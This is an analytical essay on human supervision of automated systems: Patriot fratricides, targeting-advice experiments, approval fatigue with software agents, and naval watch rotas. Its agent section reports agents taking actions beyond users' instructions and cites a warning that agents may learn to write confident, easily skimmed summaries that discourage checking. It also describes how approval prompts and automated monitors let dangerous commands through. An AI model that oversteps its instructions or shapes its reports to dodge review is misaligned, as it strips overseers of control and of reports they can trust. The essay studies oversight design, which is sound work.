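Aviation specialists had blamed accidents on complacency for years when, in 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published what they described as the first evidence of its effects from a controlled experiment. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had set out the method in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*.

Twenty-four adults did three tasks at once in a simple flight simulation. They used a joystick to keep a target centred, pumped fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level, and supervised software that monitored four gauges. In every ten-minute block, 16 faults made a needle drift from its normal position. The software corrected most of them. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the needle and press a key.

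For half the participants, the software was equally reliable in every block. It caught 14 of the 16 faults (87.5%) for six of them and nine (56.25%) for the other six. For the remaining 12 participants, it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes. Everyone worked for two hours, split into four sessions.

The two groups did about equally well in the first block. From the second block on, people with variable software did significantly better, and after the fourth they were catching more than 80% of the faults that the software missed. People with constant software caught about a third. In the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched off the gauge software. The constant group improved but did not catch up.

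Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that people soon form a fixed opinion of a machine that always behaves the same way, but keep revising their opinion of one that is inconsistent. Nobody would make targeting software worse at random to keep its supervisors alert, but planted faults, which are deliberate errors, might have a similar effect without adding any real ones.

Participants whose only task was to monitor the gauges detected faults very efficiently, however reliable the software was, so the experiment does not show that someone with nothing else to do becomes complacent. In the main experiment, the instructions also told people to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, and a missed fault corrected itself after ten seconds, so neglecting the gauges had little consequence. A supervisor who only reviews proposals may be less vulnerable to complacency, at least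 at first. But many supervisors also answer radio calls, write reports and follow several chat channels, and these tasks compete for attention with a check that almost never finds an error.

Faults are also much rarer in real work than in the experiment, where the software missed 12 or 42 an hour. The night-shift supervisor might meet only one every five hours. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency would also limit performance with software that was at least 99% reliable. That is plausible, but their experiment did not test it.

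### How Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot needs an operator's authorisation to fire at an aircraft or missile, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a US system built to fight nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where far more things can confuse it. Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air-defence systems, says that early studies found the automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft, and that the first official guidance told crews not to use it. After Patriot engaged Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the Army came to trust the automatic mode without good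 reason. Hawley warned of the danger in a 1992 paper, but over the following years the Army reduced both the training and the experience of its crews.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

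The British inquiry found several contributing causes. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered weapons worldwide and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. Their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and did not focus on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

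This accident only partly fits the definition of automation bias, because the crew had little evidence against the machine and the silent IFF seemed to confirm what it showed. U.S. Central Command concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" under the existing rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The people who had trusted the machine too much were mainly those who approved its criteria and trained crews to obey it. A better-rested crew with the same display and the same minute to decide might well have fired too.

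After the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before the system could engage, so they had crews keep the launchers on standby. On 2 April, a false ballistic missile appeared on the displays, which Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference. In his account, the officer in charge at the battalion command post said "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, and the order removed the only thing stopping them from firing. The interceptor flew to where the false missile should have been, searched with its own seeker and struck a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

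Central Command's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), describes the decision differently. In that account, two batteries and a command centre all took the jet for a missile, and each report made the others "increasingly confident" that the threat was real. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. If that is right, people chose to fire because several mistaken reports looked like independent confirmation, and the problem calls for evidence from a different kind of source. Hawley's account, in which the officer had not yet decided to fire, calls instead for controls that do what an operator under stress expects.

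Accounts also differ on blame. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the inquiry found soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but the published summary did not explain how. Hawley says the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he did not abort the missile in flight, a judgment Hawley calls hindsight. Central Command told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted.

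Patriot was usually right about friendly aircraft, but that was of little use to its crews, who needed to know how often a missile symbol was wrong. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days, all of them probably successful, amid some 41,000 coalition flights. The batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, which is about one for every 20,000 flights but 18% of the 11 targets they engaged. With so few enemy missiles in the sky, even a very small rate of misidentification could account for a large share of the missile symbols crews saw. The true share of false symbols may have been higher than 18%, because this count leaves out any false alarms at which crews did not fire.

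The Board recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific permission. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get permission, so in Hawley's view the decision effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more missiles came, so the restriction was never tested. It was still in place when he wrote in 2017.

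The Army has since accepted that the system can be wrong. It added oversight of firing decisions, included incidents like those of 2003 in training and taught crews how to query the machine's identifications. But it did not substantially lengthen the training, and soldiers still moved on before they became truly proficient. Hawley reports that similar errors continued in operational tests, particularly when events did not follow the script. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated. His evidence is partly personal and he had been warning the Army for years, but official reviews support his two main points, that crews had learned to trust the software and had too little control over it.

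### Experiments with AI advice on targets

Patriot's software is decades old, and people may respond differently to something they know as AI. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this in a 2024 study of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. Many then received advice from a human analyst or an AI and could change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more knowledge were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most.

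An army that gives its supervisors a one-day introduction to AI might therefore do more harm than good. But Horowitz and Kahn did not assign people to different levels of experience, so something else about the experienced participants could explain the pattern. Their participants were also members of the public with no responsibility for real aircraft.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues studied simulated decisions to kill in two experiments, also published in 2024. Participants briefly saw images marked as showing enemies or civilians, then had to recall which was which and decide whether to launch a drone strike. A robot AI adviser randomly agreed or disagreed with each decision. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision about 60% of the time. Their initial decisions were right about 70% of the time, but their final decisions were right only about half the time.

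Changing one's mind is not always a mistake, however. When a person and a machine disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. If the person is right with probability h and the machine, independently, with probability a, the odds that the machine is the one that is right are

a(1 − h) / h(1 − a)

These odds favour the machine whenever it is more accurate than the person. Someone who is right 70% of the time and believes the machine is right 80% of the time should expect the machine to be right in 63% of their disagreements. The participants' main error may have been assuming without evidence that the robot was good at the task. Still, a 63% chance of being right is poor grounds for killing someone, and a careful supervisor would defer to the machine much more readily when it classifies a person as a civilian than as an enemy.

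Neither experiment reproduces the pressures of a command. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, point out that an operator who wrongly overrides the machine takes the blame personally, whereas one who follows bad advice can blame the machine. Superiors who readily approve its recommendations also set an example for their subordinates. If the officers who described Lavender are right, commanders judged them partly by how many targets they produced. These incentives can lead an officer who fully understands that the machine makes mistakes to give the same approvals as one with automation bias. Training about bias will not help an officer who is right to think that objecting would damage her career.

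### When skipping a check is reasonable

NASA's incident-reporting system defined complacency as a lack of vigilance based on an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". But looking less often at a reliable system can be justified, as the engineering psychologist Neville Moray argued around 2000. A person with several things to watch should look least often at the one that seldom fails, and she will then miss some of its failures even if she divides her attention as well as anyone could. Missed failures therefore don't prove complacency unless an investigator also shows that she looked less often than an ideal monitor would have.

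The cost of checks gives a rough standard. If a proportion p of proposals is faulty, a check takes t minutes and catches a share d of the faults, then finding one fault takes on average

t / (p × d) minutes

If a two-minute check catches 85% of faults, reviewers spend about two hours per fault caught when one proposal in 50 is faulty, and 39 hours when one in 1,000 is. Preventing a strike on the wrong building is clearly worth two hours of work, and probably worth 39. Even two hours is far too long to spend catching a misfiled invoice. So even when the software is equally reliable, skipping most checks can be sensible in an office but indefensible in a targeting cell.

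Moray's objection explains part of the 1993 results. Participants were told to put two other tasks first, and they lost almost nothing by missing a fault on the gauges. However, the two subgroups of the constant group detected about the same share of faults, even though the software missed seven per block for one subgroup and only two for the other. People who were sampling rationally should have looked more often when failures were three and a half times as common. With six people in each subgroup, the study could have missed a moderate difference, so this result casts doubt on the rational account but doesn't refute it.

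An evaluator can look for the same kind of response at a real post. A supervisor who samples sensibly checks more after she finds an error, when bad weather makes the software less accurate, and when a mistake could kill many people. She can usually explain in advance which proposals she would pass with a brief look. Neglect is more likely if she always checks one in ten, or checks fewer as the evening goes on although the machine hasn't changed. The evaluator can find this pattern in a log of which images she opened, but also needs to know how many faults she catches among the proposals she checked, because the log doesn't record whether she looked with an open mind.

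Sensible sampling also depends on the supervisor knowing the machine's error rate. If nobody tells her about missed faults, her bad approvals look like successes, and her confidence grows whether or not the machine is reliable. The night-shift supervisor's two hundred approvals were "correct as far as she knows", but if she had skimmed most of them, she learned very little from them about the machine's reliability.

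### Whether tired people rely on machines more

Agreeing with a machine takes less effort than checking it, so tired supervisors will probably agree more often. Some support comes from a 2012 driving-simulator study by Catherine Neubauer and colleagues, in which fatigued drivers were more likely to switch on automated driving when they had the choice.

People supervising several drones at once do not seem to follow this pattern. In one two-hour simulation, 131 students each supervised four drones and could accept or change the software's recommendations. They counted symbols on a map in one task and decided whether the software had marked the right tanks for attack in another. The software was right 60% of the time for some participants and about 87% for others. Over the session, participants became much less engaged and, after about 45 minutes, left more images unexamined. But they also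 agreed with the software less often about the tanks, particularly when it was unreliable. They followed it more than its accuracy justified at first, and less than its accuracy justified by the end. There was no clear trend in the counting task.

The researchers suggested that judging the software's advice took effort, and that people stopped doing it as they tired. Participants may instead have just made more mistakes. Someone who guesses on a yes-or-no question agrees with the machine only half the time, however accurate it is, so careless answers can look like independent judgment. The experiment also tested the effects of boredom and long work, not lost sleep.

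In a 2011 study, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested people on a simulated life-support system after a long day awake. If anything, the sleepy participants checked the machine's diagnoses more carefully. People who know they are tired may compensate, at least for one night in a laboratory. A commander therefore cannot assume that a tired supervisor will approve everything. The supervisor may also reject sound proposals because she has misread them, so a falling approval rate late in a watch is not evidence that she is thinking harder.

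### When a supervisor makes the results worse

Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. A supervisor catches 30% of the wrong ones and wrongly overrides 1% of the correct ones. She fixes six errors and adds about ten (1% of 980), so the total rises from 20 to nearly 24. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the organisation would do better without her review.

To break even, she has to fix as many errors as she adds. With 9.8 needless overrides and 20 faults, she needs a detection rate of 49%. More generally, if she wrongly overrides a share f of sound recommendations and a missed error costs R times as much as a needless override, she is worth having when her detection rate exceeds

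f × (1 − p) / (p × R)

In the example, the supervisor must catch at least 49%/R of the machine's errors to be worth having, where R is how many times worse a missed error is than a needless override. She now catches 30%, so she is worth having if R is at least 1.63. If a wrong recommendation means a strike on a school and a needless override means a truck gets away, R is far higher than that, and even a mediocre supervisor is worth having. In missile defence, R can fall below one, because an override may let a missile through to a crowded base. If R is 0.5, she must catch 98% of the errors.

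She could also become more or less willing to object. In the terms of signal detection theory, her figures correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of 1.8. If that stays the same and she always uses the cut-off with the lowest expected cost, the model gives these results:

| Cost of a missed error relative to a needless override | Detection rate needed if she overrides 1% of sound recommendations | Errors fixed at her best cut-off | Errors added at her best cut-off |
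|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.9% | 10 | 37 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 18 | 301 |

When a missed error and a wrong objection do equal harm, even the supervisor's best cut-off for objecting barely changes the outcome. When a missed error does a hundred times as much harm, she should object to nearly a third of all recommendations, and most of her objections will be wrong. Her commander should therefore tell her the relative harm of the two mistakes before the watch begins.

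As software becomes more accurate, a human supervisor's needless overrides become harder to justify. If only two in 1,000 recommendations are wrong and she overrides 1% of the sound ones, she adds about ten errors and can fix at most two. Even if she caught both, a missed error would have to be about five times as harmful as a needless override for her supervision to be worthwhile.

The easiest improvement may be to have an objection send the case to a second reviewer instead of cancelling the strike. A needless objection would then add half an hour of work rather than lose the target, provided that the target can wait. At the middle setting in the table, she would send about 47 of every 1,000 recommendations for review. At 20 recommendations an hour, that adds about 23 hours of work for every 50 hours she spends on watch. The second reviewer should examine the evidence before seeing either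 the software's label or her verdict. Otherwise the second opinion may only repeat the first, much as the operators in 2003 took one another's mistaken reports for confirmation.

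## Decide which actions of software agents need approval

A supervisor has to look at every proposal, even if a second reviewer sees only the ones the supervisor objects to. Companies that build software agents increasingly doubt that reviewing every proposal is a good use of anyone's attention. A software agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out a task by running commands, editing files, sending messages or buying things. Traditionally, the agent pauses before each such action and shows a prompt describing it, and the user accepts or refuses. This keeps the user in the loop, but the user often has to respond hundreds of times a day, mostly to approve harmless actions.

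Many approval prompts give users little information about what they are agreeing to. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most show a single line with the raw command, which a programmer may be able to judge but most other people cannot. Even programmers can be misled by a command such as "python3 setup.py", which looks like a routine installation but runs whatever code the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that inadequate user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 they had approved a prompt that did not make the effect clear (a few reports involved both). Because the reports cover only cases in which something went wrong, they cannot show how often prompts prevent damage.

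### Prompts arrive faster than people can read them

One programmer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) said that approvals defeated the purpose of a fast agent "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". At that rate, a user gets 360 prompts an hour. If each takes 15 seconds to read properly, approvals alone bring the user's utilisation to 150%.

Agents also work for longer stretches and in greater numbers than they used to. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in early January 2026, one in a thousand stretches of work by Claude Code, the company's programming agent, lasted more than 45 minutes. In late September, the equivalent threshold was less than 25 minutes. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually runs three or four sessions in parallel. Four agents that each produced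 a prompt every ten seconds would need six full-time reviewers. Some agents also start other agents, whose work is even harder to follow. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways such systems can fail.

### How often people approve

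People who face this many requests tend to develop approval fatigue, the habit of approving without reading after many routine prompts. Even a well-rested person can develop it.

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of approval prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. These figures do not prove that people have stopped reading them, since a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were sound.

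Experienced users approve fewer actions manually but interrupt the agent more often. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupt rises from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to active monitoring, which is plausible. However, users most often interrupted to supply missing information or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Interrupting to give better instructions shows that users are paying attention, but not necessarily to safety.

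Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' survey questions on permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher.

The best evidence on how often people catch dangerous commands comes from an experiment by Anthropic. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check, in which another model reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

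Anthropic sells the product and was arguing for the automated check. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and people protecting their own work would presumably do better. Testers who saw the command after 50 prompts may also have been those who clicked fastest, so fatigue may explain only part of the decline. It is more worrying that testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even near the start, before they had much time to develop a habit. Showing people fewer prompts would not fix that unless they also understood the prompts and had a reason to read them.

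Having these testers review the commands that the automated check let through would not have helped much either, because they caught only six of those 116.

Anthropic made the check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans in August, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that this is better than constant prompts, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past the check. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond an agent's instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

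Other companies have told NIST, the U.S. standards agency, that requiring approval for every action is hard to sustain. Microsoft argued that only high-impact or uncertain actions should need a person's approval, and Perplexity described approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. All of these companies benefit commercially from agents that interrupt less, but the experiment and the practitioners' accounts support the same conclusion.

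### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

In *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026), Bedard, Kropp and colleagues surveyed 1,488 American workers for the Boston Consulting Group. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced "brain fry", a kind of mental fatigue, and that people who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk. ITPro, a technology news site, reports shares of 18% in software engineering and about 9% among managers. The behavioural scientist Michael Hallsworth writes in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* that people who did a lot of oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue.

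The survey was taken at one point in time, so it cannot show whether agents exhaust people or whether people with exhausting jobs run more agents. It also measured how people felt, not how many errors they missed. Hallsworth distinguishes people who have too much to verify from people who have too little to do. Limiting the number of agents might help the first group, while the second needs more involvement in the work. The same person may have both problems in one day.

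Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn of a more lasting harm in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who hand work to agents lose the skills they need to judge it. This extends Bainbridge's point about operators who get out of practice.

The cited studies show parts of this process. In one, people who wrote essays with a language model had reduced connectivity between brain regions. In another, experienced developers who were interviewed trusted an agent to do what its plan said and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other research links sustained use of AI to weaker critical thinking and declining skills.

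Mitchell and colleagues go further, holding that current ways of building and deploying agents make oversight worse and that the damage may spread through training. If developers treat a tired person's approvals as a sign of good work, later agents may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that discourage checking. The evidence that people take shortcuts is much stronger than the evidence for this feedback loop. Writing an essay with AI differs from supervising an agent, and a developer who takes shortcuts may still be able to review code properly when she has to. To show that the job itself erodes supervisors' ability, researchers would need to follow them for months and measure what they catch.

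They also answer three opposing views:

- Some people expect users to adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while keeping track of a changing plan. The rise in interruptions among experienced users suggests that some adaptation does happen, though it doesn't show that they catch more harmful actions.
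- Others think better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but note that explanations can be wrong or make people trust the agent too much, and that no interface can make up for an overlong session.
- The most optimistic view is that better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on people's preferences rewards fluent, agreeable output even when it lowers people's guard.

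Their remedies include regular practice at the task without AI, which is sensible even if the decline turns out to be modest.

### Four harmful actions among 400

Suppose an agent takes 400 actions a day, four of them harmful. A reviewer who checks all 400 catches 30% of the harmful ones, or 1.2 a day on average. If a filter shows her only the 50 riskiest actions, including three of the harmful ones, and she catches 90% of those three, her average rises to 2.7. Checking all 400 for 30 seconds each takes three hours and 20 minutes, while checking 50 for two minutes each takes half that time.

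The result depends above all on how well the filter ranks risk, and then on how much better she becomes with a short list. The table shows how many harmful actions she would stop per day, compared with 1.2 for the full list:

| Harmful actions among the 50 | She catches 30% | She catches 60% | She catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
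| 4 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |

A filter that chose at random would pass on an average of only half a harmful action a day for review, so even a very careful reviewer would catch fewer than with the full list. If the filter finds three of the four, she will catch more than with the full list as long as she spots over 40% of the harmful actions she sees. The fourth runs without review, so the filter must not miss the most destructive kinds of action, even if that makes the list longer.

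The jump from 30% to 90% is an assumption, and probably a generous one. In Anthropic's experiment, the detection rate was 17% for the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. At those rates, she would stop about 0.26 harmful actions a day with the full list and 0.51 with the short one. The filter would roughly double the number she stops, but about three and a half harmful actions a day would still go ahead.

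An experiment with 113 people from outside the software industry gives another reason for caution. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had them supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. When a model filtered the list down to ten actions, including all seven, people blocked 53.9%, so the shorter list brought no visible improvement. But people spent only about two minutes in total on their decisions, so they had little chance to tire. Some of the seven actions were also only mildly excessive, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which most participants were happy to allow.

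*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) also found that reviewing every action was less safe than reviewing some of them. The result comes from a simulation with no human participants, which assumed that reviewers become less reliable as their load grows.

### Alternatives to approving every action

**Reviewing plans** lets the user judge the whole task before the agent starts. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual requests, so they evidently give plans more thought, but many of those rejections may concern design rather than safety. A plan leaves out details, and an agent may depart from it. The user therefore also needs to review the result, preferably as a list of changes that groups related edits.

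**Limiting permissions** prevents some harm without anyone having to pay attention. An agent confined to one folder, with no access to passwords or the network, cannot leak a customer database however careless its user is. But useful work often needs wider access, and users then loosen the limits. Anthropic found that 43% of active users of its command-line version had rules allowing entire programming languages, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything.

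Asking users to write better rules may not help. A third group in Yan's experiment set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Overall they blocked 97 of 245 excessive actions (40%), a smaller share than people who had set no rules. Some of this group joined later without random assignment, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, an organisation would do better to set firm limits itself than to leave them to each user.

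Many approvals are unnecessary when **actions can be undone**. Claude Code's automatic mode allows edits inside a project without a check because programmers can review them afterwards with version control, which stores earlier copies of the files. Mistakes can be reversed this way only if someone notices them and the agent cannot delete the copies. Version control also cannot recall a message that has already reached a customer.

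**Prompting only for irreversible steps** saves the user's attention for them. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible. At that rate, the agent with 400 actions a day would produce about three prompts, few enough for someone to read each one properly. The estimate came from a model that looked at actions one at a time, but harm can also build up through steps that each seem harmless. A script may also hide an irreversible step, so the check has to examine what a command would do, not just its name. The prompt should state plainly what will change and whether the user can reverse it, as Salerno and colleagues recommend.

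For most office and programming work, a sensible arrangement is to combine firm limits, an automated check and reliable backups, and to ask a person to approve the plan and the few steps that can't be undone. This would reduce the workload much less in a targeting cell, where every strike is irreversible and the night-shift supervisor would still have to decide on all 20 proposals an hour.

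## Rotate supervisors and work out how many are needed

A targeting cell that needs a person to decide on every strike must have someone at the console at all hours, so its supervisors must take turns. Within a shift, they can swap between the console and other work before the vigilance decrement makes them miss too many faults. Between shifts, a new team takes over so that the old one can sleep. The cell needs both kinds of rotation because neither can replace the other.

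### Time limits at the screen

Baggage screening has one of the few legal limits on how long a person may look at a screen. The European Commission (2023) requires that people who inspect X-ray images of baggage normally do so for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then spend at least ten minutes away from the images, when they can search bags or do other work. The limit applies only while images arrive in an uninterrupted flow. Two later amendments, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026), did not change the limit.

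In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) trace the 20-minute limit to general vigilance research rather than research on X-ray images, citing an airport security expert. They then tested longer sessions for four months at an international airport. Of the screeners they analysed, 22 were allowed to work for up to 60 minutes and 19 kept to about 20. Both groups worked in a room away from the checkpoint, and the software occasionally added a fake weapon or bomb to an image and recorded whether the screener noticed.

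Both groups caught just under 86% of the fake items. In the group with long sessions, detection fell over time only when images came fast, and held steady at low or average rates. As a session went on, screeners also made quicker decisions and sent slightly fewer bags for a manual search, which suggests they were saving effort.

The result is less favourable to hour-long sessions than it looks, because screeners could stop whenever they felt tired. Their sessions averaged 35 minutes, so the figures for the last part of the hour come mostly from people who felt able to continue. In a questionnaire, 15 screeners said that, on average, it became hard to continue after 39 minutes and about 32 minutes was ideal. Buser and colleagues suggest a limit of 30 to 40 minutes if other airports get similar results. Individual screeners differed much more than the effects of time and workload, so a single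 limit will be too strict for some people and too loose for others.

Two other studies help explain when breaks matter. In a simulation, Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) found that performance held up for 60 minutes with or without breaks, although people who worked straight through reported more distress. In airport records, Meuter and Lacherez (2016) found that detection declined only when screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, falling from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30.

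At 5.4 images a minute, a screener makes 324 decisions an hour. If each took 3.6 seconds, the average in the four-month study, her utilisation would be only 32%. Detection could therefore still fall if a planner kept her below the 70% ceiling but gave her no breaks. The night-shift supervisor has only 20 proposals an hour, but each needs far more thought, so neither the 20-minute nor the 40-minute figure applies directly to her post. The screening studies do suggest that she should get breaks sooner when tempo rises, but commanders are most likely to cancel breaks at those times.

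Air traffic control allows longer spells. Britain's scheme for controllers' hours has long required breaks totalling at least 30 minutes for every two hours of operational duty. In vigilance research, most of the decline comes within the first 35 minutes, so that research gives no particular reason to choose two hours. But a longer spell is reasonable for controllers because they talk to pilots and issue instructions instead of just watching, and because they have to rebuild their picture of the traffic after every change of position.

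IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, also wants to limit operational duty and breaks together to 32 hours a week, with no shift longer than seven and a half hours. It cites research by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, in which people's reactions gradually slowed when they averaged 40 hours a week of duty and breaks. IFATCA represents the people who would work less, but it has some evidence for its proposal. Few other supervisors of automated systems have a weekly limit based on how quickly they react.

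### What else keeps people attentive

Researchers have also tried remedies other than breaks. In a University of Washington dissertation, *Vigilance Decrement Measurement, Prediction, and Intervention Design in Safety-Critical Environments*, Prendez (2026) reviewed 52 studies and sorted their remedies into 18 kinds, from naps and caffeine to electrical stimulation of the brain. Prendez rated breaks, caffeine, sugar-based drinks, chewing gum and meditation as highly "sustainable".

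That rating reflects how long an intervention takes, how often people must repeat it, and whether it needs equipment or help from others, not how well it works. Chewing gum scores well because anyone can chew it, though the evidence that it helps comes from one study of 13 people. The review also left out studies that found no significant benefit, so it cannot show how often a remedy fails. Only two studies tested breaks, and 71% took place in controlled laboratories, so the review offers easy things to try but does not establish that any of the 18 interventions works reliably in the field.

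Giving bored watchers another task is a remedy that appeals to managers. In *Vigilance Decrements in a Sustained Attention Task*, French, Carretta and Flach (2011) added extra tasks to a target-spotting exercise because an earlier experiment had found that this helped. Detection still declined over time, and people did not find the work any easier. French and colleagues suggest that differences in method might explain why the two results conflict. Prendez's selection rules would have excluded their null result even if it had been recent enough.

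A supervisor's time away from the console should therefore include real rest, and any other work she does in that time should differ from supervising. Acting as second reviewer for a colleague's objections does not give her a break from looking at satellite images. Briefing the next team or updating the list of protected sites would be better.

### Naval watch schedules

Ships have to rotate people between watches without sending anyone home. The U.S. Navy has studied several watch schedules, which differ in how many people they require as well as in when those people can sleep:

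| Hours on/off | People per post | Average time on watch | Same hours every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6/6 | 2 | 12 hours a day | Yes |
| 5/10 | 3 | 8 hours a day | No |
| 3/9 | 4 | 6 hours a day | Yes |
| 5/15 | 4 | 6 hours a day | No |

A sailor on the 3/9 (three hours on watch, nine off) might stand watch from midnight to 3 a.m. and from noon to 3 p.m. every day, so she can always sleep at the same time. On the 5/10 (five on, ten off), each cycle takes 15 hours, so watches start at different times of day in a pattern that repeats every three days. In a study of 77 crew members on the 5/10 aboard the aircraft carrier USS Nimitz, sailors typically slept for only about four hours on two of the three days, then stayed awake for roughly 22 hours after one of these sleeps and 20 after the other. They still averaged about seven hours of sleep a day, so a commander who checked only the average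 would have seen little wrong.

*A comparison between the 3/9 and the 5/10 watchbills* found that sailors on the 5/10 had 15% longer reaction times on the PVT and made 59% more errors, counting both slow responses and presses before the signal appeared. It attributes this to sailors on the 5/10 sleeping at shifting times and going through long stretches awake. This is probably right, but the 5/10 also puts each sailor on watch for a third longer per day, so the timing of sleep may not account for the whole difference.

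The comparison with the 6/6 is weaker. On the destroyer USS Jason Dunham in late 2012, 41 sailors on the 3/9 slept an average of 6.46 hours a day and 11 on the 6/6 slept 5.89. With so few people on the 6/6, the true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to a little over an hour. The 6/6 sailors also spent twice as long on watch, an extra six hours a day. It is surprising that this reduced their sleep by only about 34 minutes, although sailors on the 3/9 presumably spent much of their extra time off watch on maintenance, training and meals.

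Skornyakov, Shattuck and colleagues (2017), in *Sleep and performance in simulated Navy watch schedules*, avoided the problem of unequal watch hours by comparing the 3/9 and the 5/15 in a laboratory. Both schedules require the same number of people and the same average time on watch. Participants slept only 5.6 hours per watch day on average, and their vigilance worsened as the days went on. Vigilance varied more on the 5/15. This is better evidence that regular hours help, but it also indicates that a good pattern cannot make up for too little time to sleep.

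### The 2017 collisions

The Navy had known about the 3/9 watch schedule for years before it required most ships to account for sailors' body clocks. In June 2017, the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship off Japan at about 1:30 a.m., and seven sailors died. In August, the USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore shortly before 5:30 a.m., and ten died. Official reviews mainly blamed poor training, seamanship and leadership, with fatigue as a contributing factor.

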